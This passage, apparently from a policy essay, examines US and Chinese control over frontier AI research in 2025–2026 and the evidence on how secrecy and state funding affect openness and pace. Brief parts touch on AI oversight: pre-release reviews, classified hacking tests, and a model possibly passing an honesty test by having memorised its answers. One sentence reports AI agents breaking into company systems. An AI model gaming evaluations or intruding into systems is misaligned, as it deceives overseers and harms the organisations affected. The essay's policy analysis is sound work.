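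Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, though a well-designed one could be better than several badly regulated ones. It also argues that a single project is not inevitable. Rising training costs favour fewer developers, but a second developer can still profit if total revenue is more than twice the cost of training. To stop one company from pulling far ahead, the government could require it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power used for its best model.

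### Safeguards and allies

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) describes how the government might centralise AGI development without buying a company, but takes no side on whether it should. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can make firms accept defence contracts and can control the distribution of essential supplies. The government might therefore claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Whether it could do this in practice is disputed, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

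The most important proposed safeguard is a board of technical experts with authority from Congress to approve or reject the training of new models. Staff could trigger an emergency pause, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage. Urgent warnings would go through a channel like the one American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, that channel cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

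Policy checks on a government-run AI project would depend on the same government that wanted the project. As Forethought points out, leaders can abandon a check that exists only as policy more easily than one that comes from competition.

Belfield would spread control more widely, through a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies. One model is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds with money and resources from several allied countries. Belfield ranks this option above a private or purely national project on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, relations with rivals and resistance to misuse. A national project ranks first on security. Private projects rank first on feasibility, and the allied partnership ranks last. These rankings are one researcher's judgements. The partnership would exclude China, so it might not reassure the country most likely to feel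 threatened.

Forethought has since also examined international projects, including one modelled on Intelsat, the consortium that built a shared network of communications satellites. The Intelsat-style project would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure, unlike the Manhattan Project, which pursued nuclear research to build a weapon.

### Oversight without ownership

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a middle course in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Companies would have to assess the risks of their models and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside their laboratories. The government could block dangerous training runs. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

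Companies would still own and perform the research under this plan, but they would need the government's consent for the riskiest part. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes political control of AI more generally.

If the government did take over AI companies, it might do so for reasons other than rivalry with China, such as wanting a share of their profits for the public or fearing an accident more than a foreign army. Aschenbrenner's forecast would then be correct, but that would do little to support his argument.

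## What the United States and China have done to control AI research

By December 2026, the United States and China had both gained more say over what their leading AI companies could do with their models, but neither had taken over those companies. American officials focused on who could use the strongest models and how soon, while Chinese officials were more concerned with keeping skilled people, companies and technology in China.

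### The Genesis Mission

The closest the American government has come to a Manhattan Project for AI is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched on 24 November 2025. In the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), he declared that America was in "a race for global technology dominance" and needed an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project. He gave the task to the Department of Energy, which oversees the national laboratories that grew out of the original project.

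The department is to build a platform that combines the laboratories' supercomputers with scientific data the government has collected over decades. Scientists will use it to train AI models for particular fields and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. Trump gave the department 60 days to name at least 20 problems for the platform, in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. It had 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them.

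The Genesis Mission leaves the frontier AI companies as they were. It is meant to apply AI to science rather than to build the most capable general model, and Trump's order does not stop anyone else from doing similar work. Companies and universities can join through research agreements, and the Department of Energy must set rules for who owns and sells the resulting inventions. The government decides who may use its data and computers, and some of the work may be classified. In Johansen and Kruck's terms, this is mostly collaborative capacity-building, since the government pools its resources with those of companies.

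### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government that gets its AI from private companies also has to deal with the conditions they set. Anthropic had willingly supplied the Pentagon, which in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. The company let the military use its Claude models for offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

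According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which relies mostly on undisputed facts, the Pentagon demanded in autumn 2025 the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous weapons and on surveillance. Its head, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing law had not foreseen the surveillance AI would make possible.

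On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. He told the company that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over the Pentagon.

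Anthropic refused, and Hegseth chose to exclude it. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business. The court later pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other treated it as a danger to national security. The Pentagon kept negotiating a contract with the company after blacklisting it.

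In August the court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had misused the law on supply chain risks. Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael said afterwards that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

Anthropic then lost a separate case about a designation under a different rule. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not do work the Pentagon believed the contract allowed. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

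The dispute concerned the third test, access to the results. For now the government can still exclude a supplier from defence work, which is a much weaker power than commanding one. Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court had to decide whether the government could use it to force a company to hand over a model on the government's terms.

The US government could also gain influence over AI companies by owning part of them. In mid-2026 there was talk of it taking equity stakes, as it had already done in other industries. Such stakes can bring little control. When the government bought about a tenth of the chip maker Intel in August 2025, it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

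### Reviewing models before release

The Trump administration first removed safety reviews that President Biden had required for frontier models, then "rapidly changed direction", according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*. An important reason was the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. In spring 2026 about 50 organisations could use Mythos, and Anthropic wanted to give access to roughly 70 more.

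The White House opposed this plan. Security was one reason, but officials also thought that Anthropic was short of computing power and that more customers might limit the government's own use of the model, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). If The Decoder is right, officials were acting partly to protect the government's access as a customer.

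In May Trump was about to sign an order on reviewing new AI models when he cancelled the ceremony. The White House had already invited leading AI executives (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump said he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of" America's lead in AI (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*).

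He signed a weaker version on 2 June. The draft had given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer released it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the final order allowed 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out how the reviews should work. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and the NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government early access and let officials help select the first outside users. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence for developing or releasing a model. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026),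 the law firm Ropes & Gray calls the arrangement "voluntary in form" but considers the institutions behind it significant.

The US government took stronger action within weeks. In early June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that made Anthropic cut off foreign access to two of its top models, Fortune (2026) reports. Later that month two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI confirmed to AP (2026) that it had restricted the model at the administration's request.

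| Date in 2026 | Model | Government action | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Claude Mythos Preview | White House opposed about 70 more users | Government and company kept discussing wider access |
| Early June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department imposed export controls | Anthropic suspended access, and Mythos returned on a limited basis by late June |
| Late June | GPT-5.6 | White House offices asked for a limited launch | OpenAI started with approved partners and planned a general release within weeks |

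These measures imposed delays or limited who could use a model, but none permanently banned one. Only the export controls were clearly binding. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Mythos return after Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The phrase suggests officials used the suspension to get changes from the company.

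The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework for voluntary reviews, but it did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, the tests and the thresholds for a covered model are classified but the framework is not, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026).

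It may be sensible to keep the tests secret, since publishing them could show attackers what to aim for, but secrecy about the review procedure is harder to justify and may favour large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that developers of open models were largely left out of the preview and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published. The plan does exempt lower-cost open models, however (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

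### The Accord and the NSA

On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the one-page agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". Vice President Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

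Deadlines came later, on 3 December, when the White House said that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor could find problems that a company would prefer to ignore, but the Accord does not give the government power to stop a release.

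The NSA may already have more influence than these public arrangements suggest. VandeHei reports that it examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He says the administration rejected or pulled back some models but does not name them, so they could include the three cases from spring and June. Barrett notes that the agency denies slowing AI. In August, its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary tests, according to Government Executive's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often the agency objects or what happens to a company that ignores it.

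### China's controls on people, companies and exports

China restricts foreign travel by individual AI researchers. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal secrets, or that the United States might detain an executive to gain leverage in negotiations. China has since required AI specialists and their families to get official approval for foreign travel, and it introduced new exit rules in September 2026.

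A travel rule affects where a researcher's knowledge can go, because much technical skill passes from person to person, as Taylor found. It does not change who employs the researcher or what the researcher works on. Including families probably makes the rule more effective, since a specialist will find it harder to emigrate if their spouse and children need permission to leave.

Moving a company abroad does not necessarily free it from the Chinese government's control. Manus, which makes AI agents, had Chinese founders and moved to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced that it would buy Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion. China's Commerce Ministry said in January 2026 that it would check whether the deal complied with laws on export controls, technology exports and overseas investment, and China later forced the companies to unwind the deal.

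Manus had built its product largely on other companies' models, including Claude, so China was not protecting a Chinese frontier model. It may have wanted to discourage other founders from taking staff and technology abroad. Economic rivalry explains such a motive at least as well as fear of attack does.

China has also proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies. In 2020, it similarly restricted exports of recommendation algorithms while the United States was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok. Exporters of a restricted technology need a licence, which lets officials block foreign sales without taking over domestic research. The government could still change the 23 proposed controls.

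Requiring registration before open release affects publication more directly. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have generally had to pass a security assessment and register the service. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot withdraw copies that others already have. Applying the registration requirement to open releases gives officials notice before a model spreads beyond their control, and a veto over publication if they can refuse registration.

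### What remains in private hands

Companies still do most of the frontier AI research in both countries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google choose what to develop, employ the researchers and sell the results. Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot do the same in China, although the state has ways to influence them. In 2021, for example, a state-backed investor bought 1 per cent of an important ByteDance subsidiary and gained the right to appoint a director.

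| Test | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who performs the research | Mostly companies, while national laboratories apply AI to science | Mostly companies, alongside universities and state laboratories |
| Who decides on publication | Mostly companies, outside classified work | Companies, subject to registration and limits on technology exports |
| Who decides on access | Companies, but the government has restricted or delayed several models | Companies, but the government controls public services and can block foreign deals |

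Neither government has a monopoly by these tests. China has more formal power over publication, while the most forceful American measures affected access.

### How well the theories predicted this

Johansen and Kruck's theory predicts hard regulation (binding rules with enforcement) when rivalry is strong and technology changes fast. Both conditions held in 2025 and 2026. The theory correctly predicts that research would stay with private companies, and the American export controls are a good example of hard regulation. Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use" in every AI contract also fits, because strict purchasing terms count as regulation under the theory.

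But the same administration ruled out compulsory licences and let the companies police themselves under the Accord, which is soft regulation. The Genesis Mission pools public and private resources, and the NSA's classified tests give the government some expertise of its own. The United States used elements of all four modes in about a year. Supporters of the theory can cite the export controls and critics can cite the Accord, but the theory provides no clear way to decide which matters more.

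The difference between hard and soft regulation may also be smaller than it looks. OpenAI received its request only weeks after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw models. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused the Pentagon and lost its government business. A company aware of these cases might treat a request as an order. Testing the theory properly would require knowing what happens to companies that refuse, and most of that evidence is secret.

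The evidence supports the trade-off behind the theory better than it supports the theory's prediction about rules. Trump postponed his order because he feared losing the American lead, and then signed one with a shorter review. The government also discussed using Mythos in sensitive work while it was in court defending its blacklisting of Anthropic. It evidently found the company's expertise hard to replace.

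China fits the prediction of hard regulation more closely, since it has used binding rules on services and blocked a foreign purchase. This supports the prediction less than it seems to, because the Chinese government regulated internet companies strictly long before the current AI race. A theory that each country keeps its established approach would have predicted much the same.

Of Leung's 2019 forecasts about the United States, the one about export controls has proved the most accurate. She also correctly predicted that the controls would meet resistance. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that America would depart from its policy of favouring innovation "at our peril", according to Axios. But Leung expected the controls to work poorly on software, as they had in cryptography. Anthropic could cut off foreign customers quickly because they used its models over the internet and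 never received a copy. Her doubts still apply to open-weight models, which users can download.

She also predicted that companies would divide over military work, and they did. The dispute differed from the one at Google in 2018, when employees objected to a military contract, because Anthropic wanted military customers and accepted most of what they asked for. Its leaders refused two uses, and Hegseth said that its competitors had raised no such concerns.

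Leung's forecast that researchers would lose influence through visa rules and reviews before publication has less support. Apart from cryptography, the main American measures of 2025 and 2026 restricted AI models rather than papers. China's travel approvals come closer to what she described, but her model was not about China. She did not foresee that American officials would examine commercial AI models before release, although she warned that rivalry with China might let the government direct its industry more closely.

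### Whether rivalry was the reason

American officials did talk about rivalry with China. Trump justified the Genesis Mission as part of a race, and his June order refers to protecting American technology from theft by adversaries. But in May he had cited the same race as a reason not to sign the order, and Sacks used it to argue against restrictions. Rivalry gave officials reasons both to control companies and to leave them alone, so it cannot by itself explain what they did.

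The timing suggests that the technology's abilities, rather than rivalry with China, led the US government to intervene in AI releases. The United States already saw China as its main rival in early 2025, when Trump was removing Biden's AI rules. The government began to intervene after Anthropic had shown what Mythos could do. Rivalry may still have made those abilities more alarming. Fortune describes the restrictions as an attempt to keep such abilities from both "bad actors" and "hostile nation-states".

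Safety failures probably mattered too. They explain the Accord better than the timing of the August framework. Basu describes the Accord as Washington's response to a run of alarming failures. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the framework came weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. However, Trump's June order had already set a 60-day deadline for it, so the break-ins do not explain its timing.

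The export controls on Anthropic treated foreign users differently from Americans, which suggests a concern with national advantage. If officials had feared only accidents or crime, they would have had little reason to make that distinction, because Americans can also misuse a model. But the controls also cut off allies, so they were not aimed narrowly at China. The limits on GPT-5.6 applied to Americans as well, which fits a fear of misuse better.

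Domestic politics best explains the severity of the action against Anthropic. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and the California court found that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic. A government concerned only with China would also have had little reason to stop civilian agencies from using one of the best American models. But the appeals court accepted a security reason for the designation it reviewed, so politics may not be the whole explanation.

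Industrial policy explains much of what security competition does not. The US Genesis Mission is meant to raise productivity and speed up science as well as strengthen defence. In 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying some AI chips from the American company Nvidia, which helped Chinese chip makers and reduced China's dependence on the United States.

China's registration rules also serve an older domestic purpose, the control of public speech. The 2023 rules require generated content to reflect "core socialist values", and the government would probably want this control even if it had no foreign rival.

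## Effects on openness and on the pace of research

Economists have measured what happens when governments hide research, fund it or choose its goals. They have not been able to compare a field that a government took over with a similar field that it left alone. The evidence comes from narrower interventions, such as secrecy orders on patents, investigations of scientists and changes in military budgets.

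### The rule that keeps university research open

The main American rule on open science dates from the Cold War. It is National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). Its policy is that the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. If national security requires control, the funding agency has to classify the work, and should decide whether to do so before it awards the money. This leaves little room for officials to restrict what scientists may report about unclassified research.

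The Reagan administration adopted this rule while describing Soviet-bloc efforts to acquire American technology as a significant threat. It relied on a 1982 National Academy of Sciences study, which found that a good deal of technology had reached the Soviet Union but that universities and open publication had contributed little to the loss. Officials also argued that the free exchange of ideas made American science strong. Intense rivalry thus led the government to protect openness, at least in universities. Lobbying may have mattered as much as strategy. Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* reports that scientists "fought hard for this policy".

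The directive has two large gaps. It allows any restriction that Congress has put into law, including export controls and the born-secret rule for nuclear information. It also excludes companies' proprietary research and industrial development, so it does not protect most work on frontier AI models.

Newer rules regulate researchers' foreign connections more than their findings. A presidential memorandum of January 2021 required agencies to have grant applicants disclose foreign funding and positions. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 barred people in certain foreign recruitment programmes from federally funded projects. White House guidelines from July 2024 require institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money to have security programmes that cover foreign travel, cybersecurity and export controls. Judged by the three tests, these rules leave decisions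 about publication to scientists but give the government more say over who may do the research.

### Secrecy orders on patents

The Patent Office still issues secrecy orders like those that inventors of encryption devices received in 1978. It screens applications and sends sensitive ones to defence agencies. If the head of an agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the commissioner for patents must issue an order (Federal Register, 2025). The inventor gets no patent while the order lasts, and risks a fine or prison for discussing the invention. Agencies have to renew each order every year.

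At the end of the 2024 financial year, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to Patent Office figures compiled in Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Agencies imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before and 45 in 2020. The Navy and the Air Force asked for most of the new orders.

The increase in secrecy orders mostly shows the state keeping its own research secret, rather than closing down other people's research as rivalry with China grows. None of the 356 orders fell on the private inventors whom the Patent Office counts separately, compared with 76 in the previous four years. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) notes that most secrecy orders cover inventions by the government or its contractors. The increase may also have been brief, since the unsigned web page *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024, since updated)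 gives only 102 new orders for 2025.

Private inventors get little warning of secrecy orders because the list of sensitive subjects is itself classified. The latest public version, from 1971, included solar generators and inflatable boats. Nestor argues that the orders may violate the right to free speech, and that inventors have great difficulty getting a court to consider this.

Secrecy orders also depend on inventors applying for a patent before disclosing their work, because an order cannot make published work secret again. American law lets inventors disclose an invention first and apply within a year, and a reform that took effect in 2013 widened this allowance, especially for disclosures abroad.

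Officials have also considered using secrecy orders for economic rivalry. In 2012 the Patent Office asked for comments on extending them to economically important inventions. Industry and legal groups replied that this would deprive inventors of technical information and drive research away from the American patent system.

### What wartime secrecy did to invention

The best evidence on such secrecy comes from the Second World War, when the Patent Office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, covering roughly one application in 25, compared with about one in 5,000 between 2005 and 2015. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used government archives to identify 8,475 of the wartime applications, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He left out the Manhattan Project, whose patents mostly stayed secret after the war.

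Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, and later patents cited these more than one and a half times as often as typical patents of the same kind and year. A simple comparison of secret and ordinary patents would therefore mislead, so Gross used differences in how long inventions stayed secret. The government cancelled nearly all the secrecy orders on 30 November 1945, so an invention from 1940 could have been secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. He compared each year's secret patents with non-secret patents from the same year and field. As a check, he also examined 13,131 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but had not made secret.

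Long secrecy reduced later invention. Among firms and inventors without a contract from the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which ran much of the government's wartime research, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940, which stayed secret for longer. The difference came mainly from citing patents that other inventors filed three or four years afterwards. Inventors did eventually build on the hidden work, so secrecy seems to have prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but not to have suppressed the ideas permanently.

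Secrecy orders also changed what firms worked on. Judging by Gross's estimates for firms without OSRD contracts, a firm whose wartime applications in a field were all ordered secret was about 40 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the late 1940s than a similar firm with almost none ordered secret. The gap was still about 25 points in the late 1950s. Small firms reacted most, while large firms and government contractors showed no clear effect.

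The delay was shorter for products. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company DuPont for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in wartime patents. Almost none of the terms from secret patents were in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 they appeared as often as terms from patents that had not been secret.

The orders seem to have kept information out of print. Gross tracked 1,143 words that first appeared in patent titles during the war. Until 1945, words from secret patents were no more common in books and other patents than words from non-secret ones. Use of the words from secret patents then jumped and stayed high. Part of that jump must have other causes, because the military also eased its classification of the same technologies when the war ended, and journalists could write about radar. The test also covers only published text, so it cannot show whether foreign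 spies had obtained the inventions, as they did with the atomic bomb.

These results leave open whether a country invents less under secrecy. Some firms may have kept inventing but held their inventions as trade secrets, although Gross thinks large firms would then have reacted more than small ones. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, so the total loss may have been small.

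The difference between contractors and other firms is the finding most relevant to state monopoly. OSRD contractors could ask for permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers, and Gross found no loss of later citations to their patents. A government may therefore do little harm to the researchers it brings inside its secret system, while those it leaves outside lose access to the information and the chance to sell their inventions.

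### Investigations of scientists with ties to China

A government can make research less open without classifying any of it. In 2018 NIH began asking universities about scientists who had failed to disclose foreign support. By July 2021 the known cases involved 214 scientists, and about 90 per cent of the cases concerned China. Some scientists lost their funding or their jobs. Also in 2018, the Justice Department started the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that lasted until 2022 and led to 77 cases.

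Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, measured the effect on a much larger group than the scientists under investigation. They compared two groups of life scientists in the United States: 35,140 who had written a paper with someone in China between 2010 and 2014, and 78,086 who had worked only with scientists in other foreign countries. After 2018 the first group's publications in the main medical database fell by 2.1 per cent relative to the second group's, and citations of those publications fell by 10.1 per cent.

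The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, and was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money and on work with China. This suggests that the pandemic was not the only cause, although it cut off travel to China in particular. In interviews, 12 scientists described losing grants, students and collaborators. Several had become reluctant to start projects with Chinese institutions and had moved to other topics. Abandoned projects reduce the number of published papers only years later, so the long-run effect could be larger.

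Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, studied science and engineering as a whole and dated the change from 2016, when American political rhetoric about China became more hostile. They used CVs researchers had posted online and a large database of publications, and inferred ethnicity from names.

| Outcome after 2016 | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Ethnically Chinese students entering US doctoral programmes | 15 per cent less likely |
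| Ethnically Chinese graduates staying in the US | 4 per cent less likely |
| Output of ethnically Chinese researchers in the US | 8 to 11 per cent lower |
| Ethnically Chinese researchers in the US who stopped publishing | 10 per cent more likely |
| Output of researchers in China who had relied on American science | Little or no decline |

Formal rules cannot explain all of these changes, because many began before the main policies and affected people with no professional ties to China, including some who were probably born in America. Applications and enrolments fell more in Republican-leaning states. Flynn and colleagues conclude that many scientists stayed away or changed their work because they expected hostility. *Pandora's Box* reports that in 2024 the NIH's director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers.

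The two studies disagree about China's losses. Jia and colleagues found that the fields hit hardest in the United States also grew more slowly in China, which suggests that both countries lost. But their evidence is a correlation between fields, whereas Flynn and colleagues followed individual researchers. If Flynn and colleagues are right, the United States weakened its own science without slowing China's much.

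In both studies, scientists kept control of their research and their papers, so these losses show that rivalry can reduce openness without a state monopoly. They also suggest one likely harm of a monopoly, because a government laboratory that required security clearances would exclude many foreign researchers.

### Money, direction and pace

Some evidence supports the common view that military research speeds up technology. In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Gross and Bhaven Sampat studied the OSRD's research contracts, which were worth more than $500 million. They compared places and technologies that received more funding with those that received less, before and after the war. The places that received more funding produced more patents until at least the 1970s, and gained more high-technology firms and jobs.

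The OSRD signed more than 2,000 contracts for this work, mostly with firms and universities, instead of gathering it into government laboratories. These contractors could build on what they had learned once the war ended. The study shows how wartime money can start a local industry, but not whether the same money would have achieved more or less under permanent state ownership. A place can also gain because researchers move there from elsewhere.

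Defence money seems to encourage private research too. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2025), Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen studied industries in the rich countries of the OECD and individual French firms. Governments may favour industries that are already growing, which would make their support look more effective than it is. Moretti and colleagues therefore used changes in national defence budgets, which depend largely on military and political events. They found that a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research led firms to spend 5 to 6 per cent more of their own money on research. An earlier draft put the figure at about 3 per cent. The extra private research also raised productivity.

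Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens reached a less favourable result for defence in *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023). They studied the postwar research budgets of five American agencies and picked out changes that were not simply responses to the state of the economy. Increases in non-defence research eventually raised productivity in American business, with an estimated return of 150 to 300 per cent. Increases in defence research had no clear effect. Productivity is a poor measure of whether defence research succeeded, because a better missile does not make a factory more productive. Much of the defence budget also pays for developing particular weapons, from which civilian firms can learn little even when the work is not secret.

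Who chooses the subject of research also seems to matter. *Opening up Military Innovation* (2021), by Sabrina Howell, Jason Rathje, Van Reenen and Jun Wong, compares small firms that narrowly won Air Force competitions with those that narrowly lost. In conventional competitions, officials specified the technology they wanted. From 2018 the Air Force also ran "open" competitions, in which firms could propose anything that might be useful. ("Open" here does not refer to publication.) Winning an open competition made a firm more likely to attract venture capital, win other military contracts and patent. Winning a conventional one had no measurable effect on these outcomes, though it helped firms win more awards from the same programme.

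These findings can all be true because the governments did different things.

| Study | What varied | Who did the research |
|---|---|---|
| Gross | Whether inventors could disclose their work | Firms and individuals |
| Gross and Sampat | How much wartime money a place received | Mostly firms and universities |
| Moretti and colleagues | How much defence money an industry or firm received | Mostly firms |
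| Fieldhouse and Mertens | How much money agencies had for research | Firms, universities and government laboratories |
| Howell and colleagues | Whether officials or firms chose the subject | Small firms |

Funding tends to speed up research. Narrow instructions can reduce that benefit, and secrecy slows down researchers who would have built on the results. The Manhattan Project combined all three. It moved very fast, but its speed doesn't show how much research the secrecy held back.

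Moretti and colleagues found that defence research raised productivity through private spending, but Fieldhouse and Mertens found no clear effect on American business as a whole. An effect within particular industries might be too small or too slow to detect in national figures, or one of the estimates might be wrong.

None of the five studies covers a government that took research away from the people already doing it. Contracts and grants add to what firms can do, and firms were found to spend more when the state spends more. A takeover might have the opposite effect because it would remove firms' reason to invest. Small awards to small firms are also poor evidence about a project that employs most of the experts in its field.

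### What AI companies already withhold

If the American government moved frontier AI research into secret laboratories, it would close a field that companies have already partly closed. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, its training data or the computing power it had used, citing both competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal reviews and could delay strategically important papers on generative AI by six months.

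The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by academic researchers, scores leading AI companies on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the researchers changed the questions and added companies. In both years, companies were especially secretive about training data and computing power.

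State secrecy would therefore harm AI research less than it would have harmed physics in 1939, when almost all research in the field was public. But commercial secrets leak in ways that help the field. Researchers change employers and take their skills with them, and competitors can study a product once it is on sale. Security clearances and a ban on civilian use would stop much of this.

Gross's wartime results suggest that universities and small companies outside a government project would be hurt most, because they would lose access to the best work. Large laboratories inside the project might share more with one another than they do as competitors, and could even work faster. The comparison is loose, because wartime inventors were hiding single devices rather than a general technology that millions of people use.

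Restrictions on foreign staff might be more damaging. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022, 38 per cent of top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. If the response that Flynn and colleagues measured also holds in AI, a project could scare these researchers away, and the loss of their skills could outweigh the gain in security.

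### Secrecy and outside checks on safety

Secrecy also makes it harder to check a company's claims about safety. Suppose a company reports that its model scores well on a test of honesty. If the test questions were in the training data, the model may simply have learned the answers, and only someone who can see the data can rule this out. Outsiders who can send the model questions may find failures, but often cannot tell what caused them.

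Companies sometimes withhold information that a safety researcher would want to see. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. The company said that reading this reasoning could help it detect manipulation, but it showed users only a summary, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

Publication can improve the evidence about safety. The Chinese company DeepSeek submitted a paper on its R1 model to *Nature*, which published it in September 2025. In response to reviewers' comments, DeepSeek added details about training data and safety. It had also released the model's weights, so other researchers could test the model without asking permission.

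Secret research can still have critics. The American nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore have long reviewed each other's designs, and a government AI project could set up rival teams with full access. But these reviewers would all work for the same government and could not make their objections public. Similarly, outside experts cannot judge the quality of the American government's classified tests of models' hacking ability.

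Openness also has dangers. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished openness about source code, scientific results, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He thought that more openness would mostly be good in the short term, since more people could use the technology, but he worried about the period when developers approach very advanced AI. A leader that keeps its methods secret may have enough of a lead to stop and take precautions. If it publishes its methods, its rivals catch up, and any precaution that causes a delay may make it lose the race.

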